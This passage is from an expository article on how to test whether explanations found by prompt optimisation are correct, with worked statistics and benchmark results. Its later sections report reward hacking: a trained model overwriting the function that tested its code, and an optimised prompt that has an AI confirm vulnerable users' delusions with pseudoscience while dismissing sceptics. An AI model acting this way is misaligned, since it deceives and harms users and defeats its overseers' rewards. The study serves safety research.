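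Unlike the rule about definite answers, this sentence fairly describes a tendency in these 100 pairs. But it is wrong about what determines the labels, because whoever labelled the pairs was judging meaning, not counting words. It would fail on a pair like "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog".

A more capable executor would help. If it got 95 pairs right when judging whether one text follows from the other, the true description would score higher. But if the texts shared many words in exactly the pairs where the second follows from the first, an executor that made no mistakes would score 100% with either description, just as adding and multiplying tied on "2 2 → 4". We would then need different data to distinguish them.

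### How far accuracy counts as evidence

None of these failures makes accuracy irrelevant. How much a high score supports a sentence depends on how easily the sentence could have earned it while being false:

odds after the test = odds before × P(a score this high if the sentence is true) / P(a score this high if the sentence is false)

The same accuracy can be weak or strong evidence that a sentence is true, depending on how many false sentences could match it. Suppose an analyst considers a sentence 20% likely to be true, which is odds of 1 to 4, and a true sentence would reach the observed accuracy 90% of the time. If a false sentence would reach it 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises only to about 27%. If a false sentence would reach it 5% of the time, the ratio is 18 and the probability rises to about 82%.

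The executor largely determines this ratio. With the smallest model that Farajidizaji and Raina tested, the true instruction and its opposite scored almost the same on film reviews, so a high score would not be evidence for either. With the largest model, the opposite instruction scored 14%, so a score of 92% rules out the opposite.

High accuracy is also weaker evidence for an explanation if the executor would follow the pattern anyway. Most people who label film reviews record the sentiment, and a capable model can guess this from a review and the two possible labels, so vague or irrelevant text may be enough to get high accuracy. But suppose someone had swapped all the labels. The model had to choose between "positive" and "negative", so its accuracy on the swapped labels would be 100% minus its accuracy in the earlier table. The largest model would score 86% with the instruction to give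 the opposite sentiment and 8% with the usual one. It is hard to see how a prompt could reach 86% on such data without conveying that the labels are reversed. The smallest model would score 17% with the opposite-sentiment instruction and 18% with the usual one, so its accuracy would not show which instruction was correct even on this dataset.

Batorski and colleagues provide some evidence that unrelated text fails in such cases. They searched for prompts that, without asking for it, would make a model answer school mathematics problems with an even number, a prime number or a number below 10, whatever the right answer was. The table shows the percentage of outputs that had the desired property with these prompts and with plain commands such as "Always pick a prime number".

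| Executor | Prompt | Even | Prime | Below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | Plain command | 70.8 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| | Unrelated text | 75.2 | 14.4 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Plain command | 89.5 | 65.7 | 78.0 |
| | Unrelated text | 68.9 | 15.4 | 18.3 |

With the small model, unrelated text did slightly better than the command in all three cases. With the large model, the command did better by 21 to 60 points. So although irrelevant prompts had greatly raised the large model's accuracy, it needed the right words when the task was to produce something other than correct answers.

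A prompt appears to need little meaning to raise accuracy in general, but quite a lot to produce a specific and unusual behaviour. On GPQA, a direct command made the large model choose the first option 92.2% of the time, compared with only 56.7% for gibberish prompts. Supposedly unrelated prompts seem to be an exception, since they reached 99.7%. But they were less unrelated than they seemed, because the model that wrote them had received suggestions such as "seize the foremost truth".

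Accuracy is therefore good evidence for an explanation when the executor can do the task, follows instructions, and would not produce the right outputs without being told the pattern. The test must also compare the explanation fairly with rival prompts, including vague advice, irrelevant text and false rules that correct a bias. iPrompt's check of its core assumption included none of these rivals, and a search rarely tries them all on its own because it scores only the prompts its proposer happens to write.

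A gain in accuracy shows only that a prompt did better than the prompts it was compared with, on the data tested. In the puzzle example, the false rule beats the neutral prompt and would still do so on any number of new puzzles of the same kind. An analyst would discover the error by checking the ten undecidable puzzles separately, since the rule gets none of them right, but the overall accuracy of 77% gives no reason to do that.

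## How can one test whether an explanation is correct?

Checking the undecidable puzzles separately is one way to test an explanation with more than a single accuracy figure. The table lists six kinds of test, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest as evidence about a particular sentence.

| Test | Error it can expose | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of a planted pattern | A method that rarely finds true descriptions | A false sentence about a new dataset |
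| Null run | A sentence that the search returns whatever the labels are | A sentence about something correlated with the real pattern |
| Change of executor | A sentence that works through one model's quirks | A false rule that helps many models |
| Independent judgement on fresh examples | A sentence that is false, or that fitted the old examples by luck | A true sentence about a correlate |
| Removal of parts | Clauses that add nothing | Clauses that can stand in for each other |
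| New cases on which rivals disagree | The weaker of two rival explanations | A rival that nobody has thought of |

### Recovering a planted pattern

If researchers put a pattern into a dataset themselves, they can see whether a method finds it. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that includes many such datasets. Each dataset starts from a rule, such as "Students with an A in Math will be admitted". A program uses the rule to label invented cases and turns each case into a text. The method being tested receives only the texts and labels, so it has to work out which features matter and how they affect the label.

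The score is the hypothesis discovery rate:

discovery rate = share of the true features found × average correctness of the relations stated for them

GPT-4o judges both parts. If a method finds three of four features and the relations it states for them score 1, 1 and 0.4, the rate is the fraction found times the average score, or 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60.

The main tests ran HypoGeniC, which keeps hypotheses that predict well, with four models from 2024 and early 2025. The best model recovered 93.8% of the planted rules when a single feature determined the label, but the best result was only 38.8% when the rule was a deep decision tree, in which one feature's effect depends on several others. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, averaged 52% on a subset of the datasets. Current models would probably do better.

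A model could often guess the planted rules. Without seeing any data, the models recovered more than half of the simplest rules about college admissions and shoe sales. Liu, Huang and colleagues therefore reversed the admissions rules, so that students with an F in mathematics got in. Three of the four models still found the simple reversed rules, but the average recovery rate on the complex ones fell below 15%. A method's recovery rate on familiar rules is thus a poor guide to how well it would make the surprising discoveries for which scientists would need it most.

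Grading is another weakness. iPrompt's keyword matching counted sentences that misdescribed the task as correct, and a model used as a judge also makes mistakes. On 100 pairs of hypotheses, GPT-4o's ratings of the relations were within one point of the human consensus 78% of the time, while two people were within one point of each other 97% of the time. The discovery rate also does not penalize false hypotheses, so a method that lists twenty hypotheses, four of them true, scores the same as one that lists only those four.

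Newer benchmarks plant harder patterns. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) keeps the variable names and value ranges of real datasets but generates new observations from 351 planted mechanisms. Some mechanisms work through an intermediate variable, and others reverse direction within subgroups. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) argues that synthetic settings simplify real observations, so it takes its 300 tasks from empirical data. But the true explanation of real data is usually uncertain, which is why other benchmarks plant patterns.

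Even a perfect benchmark would measure only how often the method recovers the right explanation, not whether its explanation of a new dataset is correct. If the new data resemble the benchmark, an analyst can use that rate as an initial estimate of the probability that the explanation is correct, before testing it.

### Null runs

A null run repeats the whole search on data that contain nothing to find. iPrompt's null run emptied the data, but shuffling the labels among the real inputs is usually better because it destroys only the relation that the explanation should describe. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a similar test. Researchers train one model on correct labels and another on random labels, and the explanations for the two should differ.

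Such checks are necessary because language models sometimes report patterns that do not exist. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) asked models to identify regularities, and they sometimes gave ones that contradicted the data. o3 did so even when it had recognised the pattern as incorrect.

The comparison with null runs matters because a search can beat chance without finding anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The 2025 paper repeats the exercise with a language model whose parameters are random. Parts of the model's activity correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and a simple classifier trained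 on the activity predicted sentiment better than expected. Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations. In harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

Null runs also yield a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high when there is nothing to find:

p = (1 + number of null runs that score at least as high as the real run) / (1 + number of null runs)

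If the real run beats all 19 runs with shuffled labels, p is 1/20, or 0.05. Each shuffled run has to include the entire search, since the best of many candidates will score well even on shuffled labels.

One can also scramble the explanation and leave the data alone. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) does this with curves that show how a model's output depends on each feature. Predictions from the scrambled curves were worse than always predicting the average output, so the score depended on the curves' content. A similar check for a prompt would be to replace it with sentences that the same search found for other datasets. The unrelated prompts that raised accuracy on seven benchmarks at once would have failed this check.

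If the real run clearly beats the null runs, there is something in the data to find. The sentence may still describe it wrongly.

### Changing the executor

One can test how much a sentence's score depends on the model that reads it by giving the sentence to a different model. Liu, Huang and colleagues had four models write hypotheses for seven real tasks, such as detecting fake hotel reviews, and then gave each model's hypotheses to the others. The table shows average accuracy (%) on data from new sources.

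| Hypotheses written by | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek R1 (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 61.8 | 60.1 | 66.9 | 62.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.3 | 69.0 | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.7 | 78.0 | 68.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.1 | 74.8 | 76.2 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 65.7 | 75.0 | 72.4 | 74.9 |

Each column gives the results for one executor. Every model did best with its own hypotheses. Qwen's hypotheses added 18 points for Qwen but only 3 for GPT-4o mini, so much of the gain depended on the match between the model that wrote the hypotheses and the model that used them. But hypotheses from another model still beat no hypotheses in 11 of 12 cases, which would be surprising if they worked only through the quirks of the model that wrote them.

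Models trained on similar text may share faults, and a false rule that offsets a shared fault would help all of them. Using a new executor also doesn't protect against luck if it is tested on the same examples.

### Luck among many candidates

Suppose a search scores 1,000 sentences that are unrelated to the labels, using 100 examples, half of them positive. Each sentence gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that a given sentence gets 66 or more right is about 1 in 1,100, so the best of the 1,000 will typically get about 66. An analyst who saw only that sentence might take its 66% accuracy as good evidence that it explains the labels, even though luck alone would produce about the same score.

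The simplest remedy is to test on held-out data. On 100 fresh examples, the lucky sentence will get about 50 right. This works only if nobody has used those examples to write, choose or revise the sentence.

The alternative is to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of candidates, which gives 0.005% here. To pass, a sentence must then be right on at least 70 of the 100 examples. Many true sentences would fail. A sentence that is right 65% of the time would pass only about one time in six with 100 examples, but almost always with 400. More data helps rule out sentences that do well by luck, though it doesn't help rule out the false rule about puzzles. With 10,000 examples, the best of the 1,000 unrelated sentences would be right only about 51.6% of the time.

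*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, by Jacob Carlson, deals with this problem on a larger scale. A sparse autoencoder, trained beforehand on other text, marks which of about 10,000 concepts appear in each survey response. The program tests every concept for a difference between two groups of people, and a language model then describes the concepts that pass. If 100 of the concepts really differ and the tests detect them all, testing each concept at the 5% level would also produce about 495 false discoveries among the other 9,900. About 83% of the 595 discoveries would then be false.

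For exploration, ruling out even one false discovery may be too strict. In the November 2026 draft, Carlson instead keeps the probability of five or more false discoveries below 5%, setting the threshold by resampling the data to account for correlations between concepts. In one application, some people read an expert account that blamed inflation on pent-up demand, and a day later all participants gave their own explanations of inflation. With 758 responses and 5,420 usable concepts, the method made 162 discoveries. There were 106 when guarding against any false discovery, and 97 with Bonferroni. The original researchers had coded the answers by hand and found that mentions of pent-up demand rose by 37.8 percentage points. The method found a rise of nearly the same size in a concept described as words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending".

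Carlson also suggests a null run to check the guarantee. The analyst randomly assigns people to imaginary groups, so that any discovery is false, and counts the discoveries.

### Independent judgement on fresh examples

D5 combined a validator's judgements with a significance test, and some later methods do the same. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), one model proposes sentences about how two versions of a language model differ. A separate model then uses each sentence to predict which version wrote a new response, and the procedure limits the share of false discoveries. According to the paper, passing this test shows that a sentence reliably separates the two versions on the prompts tested, but not that every clause accurately explains why they differ.

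The validator's errors can also affect the result of the test. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) considers questions such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compares the answers from correct labels with those from a model's labels. Using the model's labels can change which differences are significant, and therefore what the researcher concludes.

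Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, measured how well models judge features such as metaphor and politically charged language. On 1,000 texts labelled by three experts, the best model had an F1 score of 0.80. When they randomly flipped 20% of the labels in their own method, ExperiGen, the number of significant hypotheses fell from 18 to 12 for news headlines and from 16 to 10 for deceptive reviews. Random errors therefore mostly hide real patterns. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a model that tends to label any long review as having "specific details" would create a false pattern.

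Accuracy can also make a poor description look good. Carlson has a model use each description to predict whether the concept is present in held-out responses, and counts a concept as well interpreted if accuracy exceeds 75%. But if a concept appears in 10% of the responses, a description that fits no responses will still yield 90% accuracy. Precision and recall, which Carlson defines but doesn't use in the applications, would reveal the problem.

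### Removing parts of the sentence

A sentence often makes several claims, and a good score may come from only one of them. The sentences about differences between language models, for example, may combine tone, style, stance and content. An analyst can remove each clause in turn and score what is left.

The meaning of a drop in the score depends on how one scores the sentence. With an executor, the test identifies text that helps the executor, even if that text is false, like the claim about definite answers in Melcer and colleagues' puzzle prompt. The test identifies claims that fit the labels if one uses an accurate validator instead.

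The test fails when two clauses carry the same information. In an invented example, readers have labelled 200 product reviews helpful or unhelpful, and a search returns "Helpful reviews are long and cite a specific detail". Each clause on its own predicts 175 of the 200 labels. The two clauses give different predictions for only four reviews, because nearly all the long reviews cite a detail and nearly all the short ones don't. Removing either clause can therefore change at most four predictions, so the score hardly changes. An analyst might conclude that neither clause matters, although removing both would leave no explanation.

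Researchers who study neural networks have the same difficulty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that disabling part of a network may leave its behaviour unchanged because another part compensates.

### Cases on which rival explanations disagree

We can't tell from the 200 reviews which clause is better. The two clauses agree on 196 of them, and since their totals are the same, each must be right on two of the four where they differ.

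The analyst therefore needs short reviews that cite a detail and long ones that don't. If these make up 2% of reviews, finding 40 means screening about 2,000, but readers need to label only the 40. The label might follow "cites a specific detail" in 32 of them and "is long" in the other 8. If labels were equally likely to follow either clause, the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be about 0.0002.

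The labels on these 40 well-chosen reviews are strong evidence that citing a detail predicts the labels better than length does when the two predictions differ. The 200 ordinary reviews were not enough to show this. The result doesn't show that length is irrelevant, since it may account for some of the other eight labels. It also doesn't rule out a third explanation, that people who have used a product for months write reviews that are helpful for several reasons and also happen to mention details.

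Testing whether citing a detail causes readers to find a review helpful requires an intervention. The analyst could take a set of reviews, add a specific detail to some chosen at random and an equally long general remark to the rest, and ask new readers to label them. If readers are more likely to find the reviews with added details helpful, then citing a detail itself makes a review seem more helpful. The brain-scanning study used the same logic when it created new stories to excite particular voxels.

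### Searches that control for rivals

Some recent methods look for rival explanations during the search. They can do this with existing data if the rivals differ often enough.

In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (June 2026), Xu, Liu and Ai let the researcher name covariates, which are other variables that might account for a difference. For example, mentions of national parks in speeches may predict a politician's party only because public land is unevenly spread across the states. The method, a version of HypotheSAEs with a different selection step, compares texts within groups that share a value of the covariate.

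The paper offers two versions for different problems. One version is for rare groups, whose patterns larger groups can hide. It subtracts each group's average from the features and outcomes, and gives rare groups more weight. The other is for patterns that reverse between groups, which can vanish when the groups are combined. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of one party's speeches and 40% of the other's before 2011, and the reverse afterwards. With equal numbers of speeches in each period, both parties use it in 50% of their speeches overall. This version adds the product of each feature and the covariate as an extra feature, so it can select a feature that matters in only one period.

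Xu, Liu and Ai tested both versions on summaries of US bills in which they had planted differences. The table shows the average similarity between the descriptions and the planted differences over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Selection method | Relevant group rare | Direction reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, as in HypotheSAEs | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Group averages removed, rare groups weighted | 0.73 | 0.45 |
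| Products of features and covariate | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| None; texts split at random | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| None; examples taken from the true groups | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Standard selection did only slightly better than the random split, which is a null run. Each new version solved the problem it was designed for and failed on the other, so the researcher has to know which problem to expect. Telling a language model the covariate for each text did not help.

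Four experts rated the helpfulness of hypotheses about real speeches and classroom transcripts. Hypotheses found only by the weighted version averaged 3.10 out of 5, compared with 2.50 for those found only by the standard method. These ratings don't measure whether the hypotheses are true. The paper acknowledges that the method can't correct for covariates the researcher leaves out and that its hypotheses are not causal claims.

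ExperiGen (February 2026) tries to find the covariates itself. One language model proposes a hypothesis, such as that longer counterarguments are more persuasive. Another decides which features to measure, runs statistical tests and reports the results. The first model then revises the hypothesis. If longer arguments also cite more sources, the next test holds citations fixed. The program accepts or rejects the hypothesis after at most a few rounds (four in the main comparisons of different versions), then moves on to a new one.

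In a set of speeches from the US Congress, HypotheSAEs had found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicted a Republican speaker (p < 0.001). ExperiGen found the same correlation, then checked which party controlled the chamber. The phrase is typical of the majority party, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. The effect vanished after controlling for session, and it reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority, where explaining the phrase by party and explaining it by majority status lead to different predictions. Ordinary held-out speeches would not have exposed the error, because 95% of them would also have come from sessions with a Republican majority.

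Sengupta and colleagues also replaced the statistical tests with a simple rule that accepted any hypothesis with at least 60% accuracy on held-out data.

| Version of ExperiGen | News headlines: accuracy (%) | Significant hypotheses | Deceptive reviews: accuracy (%) | Significant hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | 65.2 | 18 | 85.1 | 16 |
| Accuracy only | 62.7 | 5 | 80.3 | 5 |

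Accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points, while the number of significant hypotheses fell by more than two-thirds. A set of hypotheses can therefore predict nearly as well even when far fewer of them are individually significant. In a manual review, data scientists rejected fewer than 5% of the hypotheses ExperiGen had accepted, compared with 20–25% for earlier methods.

Inside its loop, ExperiGen only partly corrects for multiple tests. It divides the 5% threshold by the number of rounds per hypothesis, but not by the number of hypotheses it starts from. If it tested 30 false hypotheses, it would still accept one or two on average. Each revision also draws on earlier results from the same data, which a Bonferroni correction doesn't account for. The counts in the table are more reliable because they come from a corrected test on held-out data.

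A large consumer brand tested one of ExperiGen's hypotheses in a randomised experiment. The hypothesis, drawn from existing web pages, was that sign-up forms are 3.8 times as effective when they are horizontally centred and have a soft shadow. The brand sent half its visitors to a page with this design and half to its usual page. The new page brought in about 15,100 sign-ups, 4.4 times as many as the roughly 3,400 from the usual page. Random assignment rules out differences between the visitors as the explanation, so the redesign caused the gap. But it changed the position and the shadow together, and the company would have to test each change separately to find out whether both matter.

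## Can a prompt optimised for reward still explain something?

A search scores a prompt by its effect on an executor, which is a poor guide to the data but a better guide to the score itself. People who train language models by reinforcement learning write a reward function and often can't foresee which answers it will favour, but a prompt that earns a high reward might show them.

### Rewards with a flaw

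Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. *Steering RL Training* describes a model that learned to overwrite the function that tested its code, and did so 79% of the time after training. The flaw can also be an omission. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), misaligned behaviour increased substantially because the reward depended only on how far a model changed somebody's beliefs, and not on whether it used acceptable ways of persuading them.

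Even harmless exploits are a concern. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on low-stakes examples of reward hacking. The models then exploited rewards in new ways and, in some cases, also misbehaved more broadly.

Reinforcement learning stores what a model learns in its parameters, which people can't read directly. Developers therefore often monitor the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. But a model may write no reasoning, or may make a quick decision without mentioning it. The reasoning also covers only the inputs seen so far, so a strategy for rare inputs can stay hidden. And a developer who finds an exploit in the reasoning can't delete it from the parameters.

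*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, February 2026) suggests running a prompt optimiser on the same reward. The executor's parameters stay fixed, so anything the search learns has to go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every input. If the search finds an exploit that raises the reward, the optimiser should write an instruction to use it, probably in plain English.

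### The flawed rewards

Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA on three tasks whose rewards they had made exploitable on purpose.

| Setting | Task | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint that suggests a wrong answer | Following the hint if there is one, and otherwise answering correctly |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to simulated users with mistaken or speculative ideas, given notes on their past conversations | Agreeing with users who have followed AI advice uncritically, but not with sceptical ones |
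| Word Chain | Link words through familiar phrases, as in ROCK → ROLL → DICE, then criticise the result | Insisting that every link is sound, because the model that grades the chain also reads the criticism |

Biddulph and Carroll distinguish the proxy reward, which the search maximises, from the true reward, which measures what the designers want. The two can differ widely on Hinted MMLU. Suppose the proxy reward is one point for each favoured answer. A model that ignores the hints and answers every question correctly earns 50% of the points, while one that follows every hint and answers the other questions correctly earns 100% but gets half the questions wrong.

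The researchers then compared executors that used GEPA's prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning, over a range of hacking rates. They checked whether the executors' system prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models' chains of thought mentioned it. In all three settings, prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit in a "significant majority" of cases, while trained models that hacked at similar rates mentioned it less consistently.

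Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge that the settings favoured the prompts. They chose tasks in which a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it in writing. In coding tasks, an exploit usually takes planning, which the chain of thought tends to reveal, so the prompts might have much less of an advantage.

### What one of the prompts contains

One prompt from Targeted Sycophancy sets out a complete decision procedure. The executor must first search the notes for signs of how the user treats information. Users who consult doctors or lawyers, or who check facts, count as sceptics, and the executor should tell them that their suspicion is a delusion, a stress reaction or a mistake. Users who act on AI advice "without review" count as believers, and the executor should confirm their suspicions by citing things like covert surveillance and quantum mechanics. The models trained by reinforcement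 learning very rarely mentioned treating users differently according to trust, and were much less clear when they did mention it.

The prompt also recovered a smaller feature of the reward. It recommends advice such as "Seek therapy" for sceptics, and the reward function did require responses to these users to suggest talking to a human. Biddulph and Carroll had designed the reward, so they could check both findings against it, as researchers do with a pattern they have planted.

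Much of the prompt is false if read as a set of claims about the world. It states that a believer's suspicion is "objectively true", although the users' ideas are mistaken or speculative. It describes the reward accurately only if read as a list of what is rewarded. Melcer and colleagues' puzzle prompt falsely claims that "These puzzles always have definite answers". That claim makes some sense when read the same way, because it indicates that their executor scored higher when it answered "unknown" less often.

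The full prompt contains much else, such as rules to put the first words of most paragraphs in bold and to avoid headings. To make such prompts easier to read, Biddulph and Carroll developed a method that automatically removes instructions that don't contribute to the reward. The shortened prompt still includes the test for sceptics and believers, but not the rules about bold text. This is evidence that the test contributes to the reward and the formatting doesn't, which a reader could not have known from the full prompt.

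### Removing the exploit

If a prompt states an exploit, someone can delete that part. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, a language model removed the parts of each prompt that described reward hacking and left the rest, a step they call sanitisation. Afterwards, the proxy reward generally fell, the true reward rose and the executor hacked less often. The prompts must therefore have contained useful advice as well as exploits, and the two could be at least partly separated.

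Sanitisation also tests the explanation. If deleting the sentence about believers makes the executor stop agreeing with them, the sentence was at least partly responsible. Reading the prompt alone can't show this, because the executor may be acting on something else in the text.

The sanitised prompt still needs checking. In Biddulph and Carroll's example, it tells the executor to reply to everyone that there is "no scientific evidence" and to cite psychology and stress. This suits a setting in which users' ideas are mistaken or speculative, but a user with a well-founded worry would get a bad answer. Each run produces just one prompt, so a person could inspect it closely enough to notice such problems.

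### Text that causes an exploit without stating it

In a few cases, the language model deleted the main description of the exploit and the executor kept hacking, though less often than before. Biddulph and Carroll traced this to phrases that had survived:

- A prompt can include examples of the exploit, which the executor may imitate.
- In Hinted MMLU, a hint could take the form of a fake Python script that appeared to grade the answer. The sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the executor copy the script's answer more often.
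- In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the executor support the user's beliefs with pseudoscience.

A reader who saw only the advice about jargon would probably not guess that it makes the executor confirm delusions. The search does not favour a statement of the exploit over a phrase that merely triggers it if both earn the same reward. GEPA's prompts usually state the exploit, probably because its proposer is a language model that writes instructions, and the obvious way to get an executor to follow a strategy is to state it.

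Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one unless someone trains the proposer to write illegibly. But they also suggest training the proposer by reinforcement learning to improve performance. RLPrompt trained a much smaller model in a similar way, and many of its prompts were gibberish even though that wasn't the goal. A proposer trained only on the executor's reward could also start writing gibberish, so its training would probably need a separate incentive to keep the prompts clear.

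### When the prompt does not mention an exploit

An optimised prompt only needs to include what the executor wouldn't do anyway. An early version of Word Chain included an instruction to assess each phrase critically, but the executor often wrote no criticism even before the search began. Because it was already exploiting the reward, an optimised prompt didn't need to describe the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll fixed this by telling the executor to list as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. They conclude that an audit of a real reward might have to start with a model that doesn't already exploit it.

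The prompt therefore describes the difference between the executor's usual behaviour and the behaviour that earns more reward. With another executor, the same reward could produce a different prompt, and both could be accurate.

A search may also miss an exploit because its effect on the reward is too small. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, split the variation in reward into two parts:

variance of reward = variance between prompts + variance among responses to the same prompt

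The variance among responses comes from randomness in how the executor generates text. If this variance is much larger than the variance between prompts, a prompt's score on a few examples is mostly luck.

Suppose each response earns a reward of 0 or 1. A prompt that leads the executor to follow hints averages 0.95, and one that doesn't averages 0.45. With about five responses per prompt, this difference is twice its standard error. If a subtler exploit raises the average from 0.50 to 0.54, reaching the same ratio takes about 1,250 responses per prompt. An optimiser that tests each revision on a handful of examples would easily detect the benefit of following hints but could easily discard the subtler exploit.

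The search can also lower accuracy. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues started GEPA from a defective prompt for school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. They also criticise the search as a black box because its successive revisions are hard to interpret. A readable final prompt may therefore come from a process that is hard to follow.

A prompt that describes an exploit is therefore much more informative than one that describes none. Developers can check a described exploit by scoring some responses that use it and some that don't, and then repair the task or the reward. Biddulph and Carroll suggest removing accidental hints from the questions in Hinted MMLU, and hiding the model's commentary from the grader in Word Chain. Checking a false lead would waste some of the developers' time, but a prompt that omits a real exploit could wrongly reassure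 them.

### Learning from a trained model

In two of the three settings, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, which suggests that the prompts leave something out. Biddulph and Carroll think some strategies may be inherently hard to express in words. The search may also miss strategies that a sentence could describe, because GEPA makes a few large changes to a text, whereas reinforcement learning makes many small changes to the parameters.

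To narrow the gap, the researchers trained a "teacher" by reinforcement learning on the same task, then gave GEPA examples of its responses. This improved GEPA's prompts and partly closed the gap. It helped even when they gave GEPA only the teacher's answers, without its reasoning, so the method could work with a teacher whose reasoning is missing or unreadable.

Biddulph and Carroll suggest that this could also help people understand what a trained model has learned, by "distilling" its strategies into a prompt. The prompt is weaker evidence here, because it shows one way to get an executor to behave somewhat like the teacher, and the teacher's parameters may produce the same behaviour in another way.

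A prompt optimised for reward can suggest a hypothesis about the teacher, but only the teacher's behaviour can show whether it is right. For example, the prompt might tell the executor to agree with users who don't consult professionals, when the teacher is actually responding to how often the notes mention AI. If notes about these users nearly always mention AI more often, the two rules will produce nearly the same replies and rewards. To tell them apart, an analyst could write notes about a user who often consults AI but always checks its advice with a doctor, and see how the teacher replies.

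A good prompt for Hinted MMLU bears on several questions, and it answers them unequally well.

| Question | What the prompt offers | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| What does the reward favour? | A direct answer: following the hints | Compare the rewards of responses that follow hints and responses that don't |
| How does a separately trained model choose its answers? | A hypothesis: it follows the hints too | Move, reword or remove the hints and see how that model's answers change |
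| Why is the correct answer to a question correct? | Almost nothing | Consult sources on history, chemistry or whatever the question is about |

AutoPrompt's creators needed only a prompt's success as evidence of what a model knows, but Biddulph and Carroll need the words themselves.

Their experiments meet most of the conditions under which a high score is good evidence for a description. The executor can follow instructions, and it would not normally seek out wrong hints or sort users by how much they trust AI. Vague advice is unlikely to produce such specific behaviour. The exploits were also easy to describe in a sentence, since the researchers had designed them. It is still unclear how well the method would work on the rewards that companies actually use, because their flaws may be more subtle.

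### Imitative generalisation

Biddulph and Carroll use an ordinary optimiser with an ordinary score, and get explanations mainly because the reward is what they want to explain. To explain data, one could instead change the score and the executor. Paul Christiano proposed this in 2020 as "learning the prior", and *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version.

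The proposal concerns how to supervise a model that has learned more from data than any person could. People can't properly check such a model's answers without access to the same knowledge. Training the model on questions that people can answer may only teach it to give the answers people would give, even when it has better ones. Barnes therefore suggests searching for a text, z, that lets people use what is in the data without having studied it all.

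In the main example, people must identify dog breeds they don't know. They have a set of labelled photos, D, in which every husky happens to be on snow, and a set of unlabelled photos, D′, in which some huskies are on grass. A neural network trained on D might learn that a photo with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. This works on D and fails on D′. The procedure for avoiding the mistake is as follows:

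1. People judge how plausible various sets of instructions for labelling dogs are, and a model learns to imitate their judgements.
2. People judge how likely a label is for a given photo, assuming that a given set of instructions is true. A second model learns to imitate these judgements.
3. A program uses both models to search for the best instructions. As it reaches new candidates, people judge some of those too, and the models learn from the new judgements.
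4. People use the winning instructions to label a sample of photos from D′. A final model learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

The winning text is

z* = argmax over z of [ log P(z) + log P(y₁ | z, x₁) + … + log P(yₙ | z, xₙ) ]

Each probability is a person's judgment or a model's imitation of one. P(z) is how plausible people find the text z before they see the data, and each remaining term is the log-probability they give to the correct label if they assume the text is true.

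Suppose D has ten photos of huskies, and people give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each photo under either of two hypotheses, a sensible one and one about white pixels. Before seeing the photos, they give the sensible hypothesis a probability of 0.2 and the one about white pixels 0.0002.

| Hypothesis | Plausibility (log) | Fit to ten photos (log) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf | −1.61 | −1.05 | −2.66 |
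| A photo with a white lower half shows a husky | −8.52 | −1.05 | −9.57 |

Both hypotheses fit the photos equally well, so the more plausible one wins. But plausibility counts only once, while any difference in fit grows with the number of photos. If the rule about white pixels gave the correct label a probability of 1 on every photo, it would overtake the sensible description at 66 photos. The method therefore protects against an implausible shortcut that fits about as well as the truth, but less reliably against one that fits better.

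### Changing the score and the executor

Without P(z), the formula has the same form as the one that defined ŝ. Zhou and Ou's BayesPO also adds a term for the prompt, but that term is the prompt's probability as text under a language model. It would barely penalise the sentence about white pixels, because the sentence is fluent. Barnes's term, P(z), is low for that sentence because people consider it absurd as an account of dogs.

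The other change is to replace the executor with people. A model may imitate them to save time, but it is trained to match their judgements, whether or not those are correct. Gibberish and general advice should then earn no reward, as with a validator.

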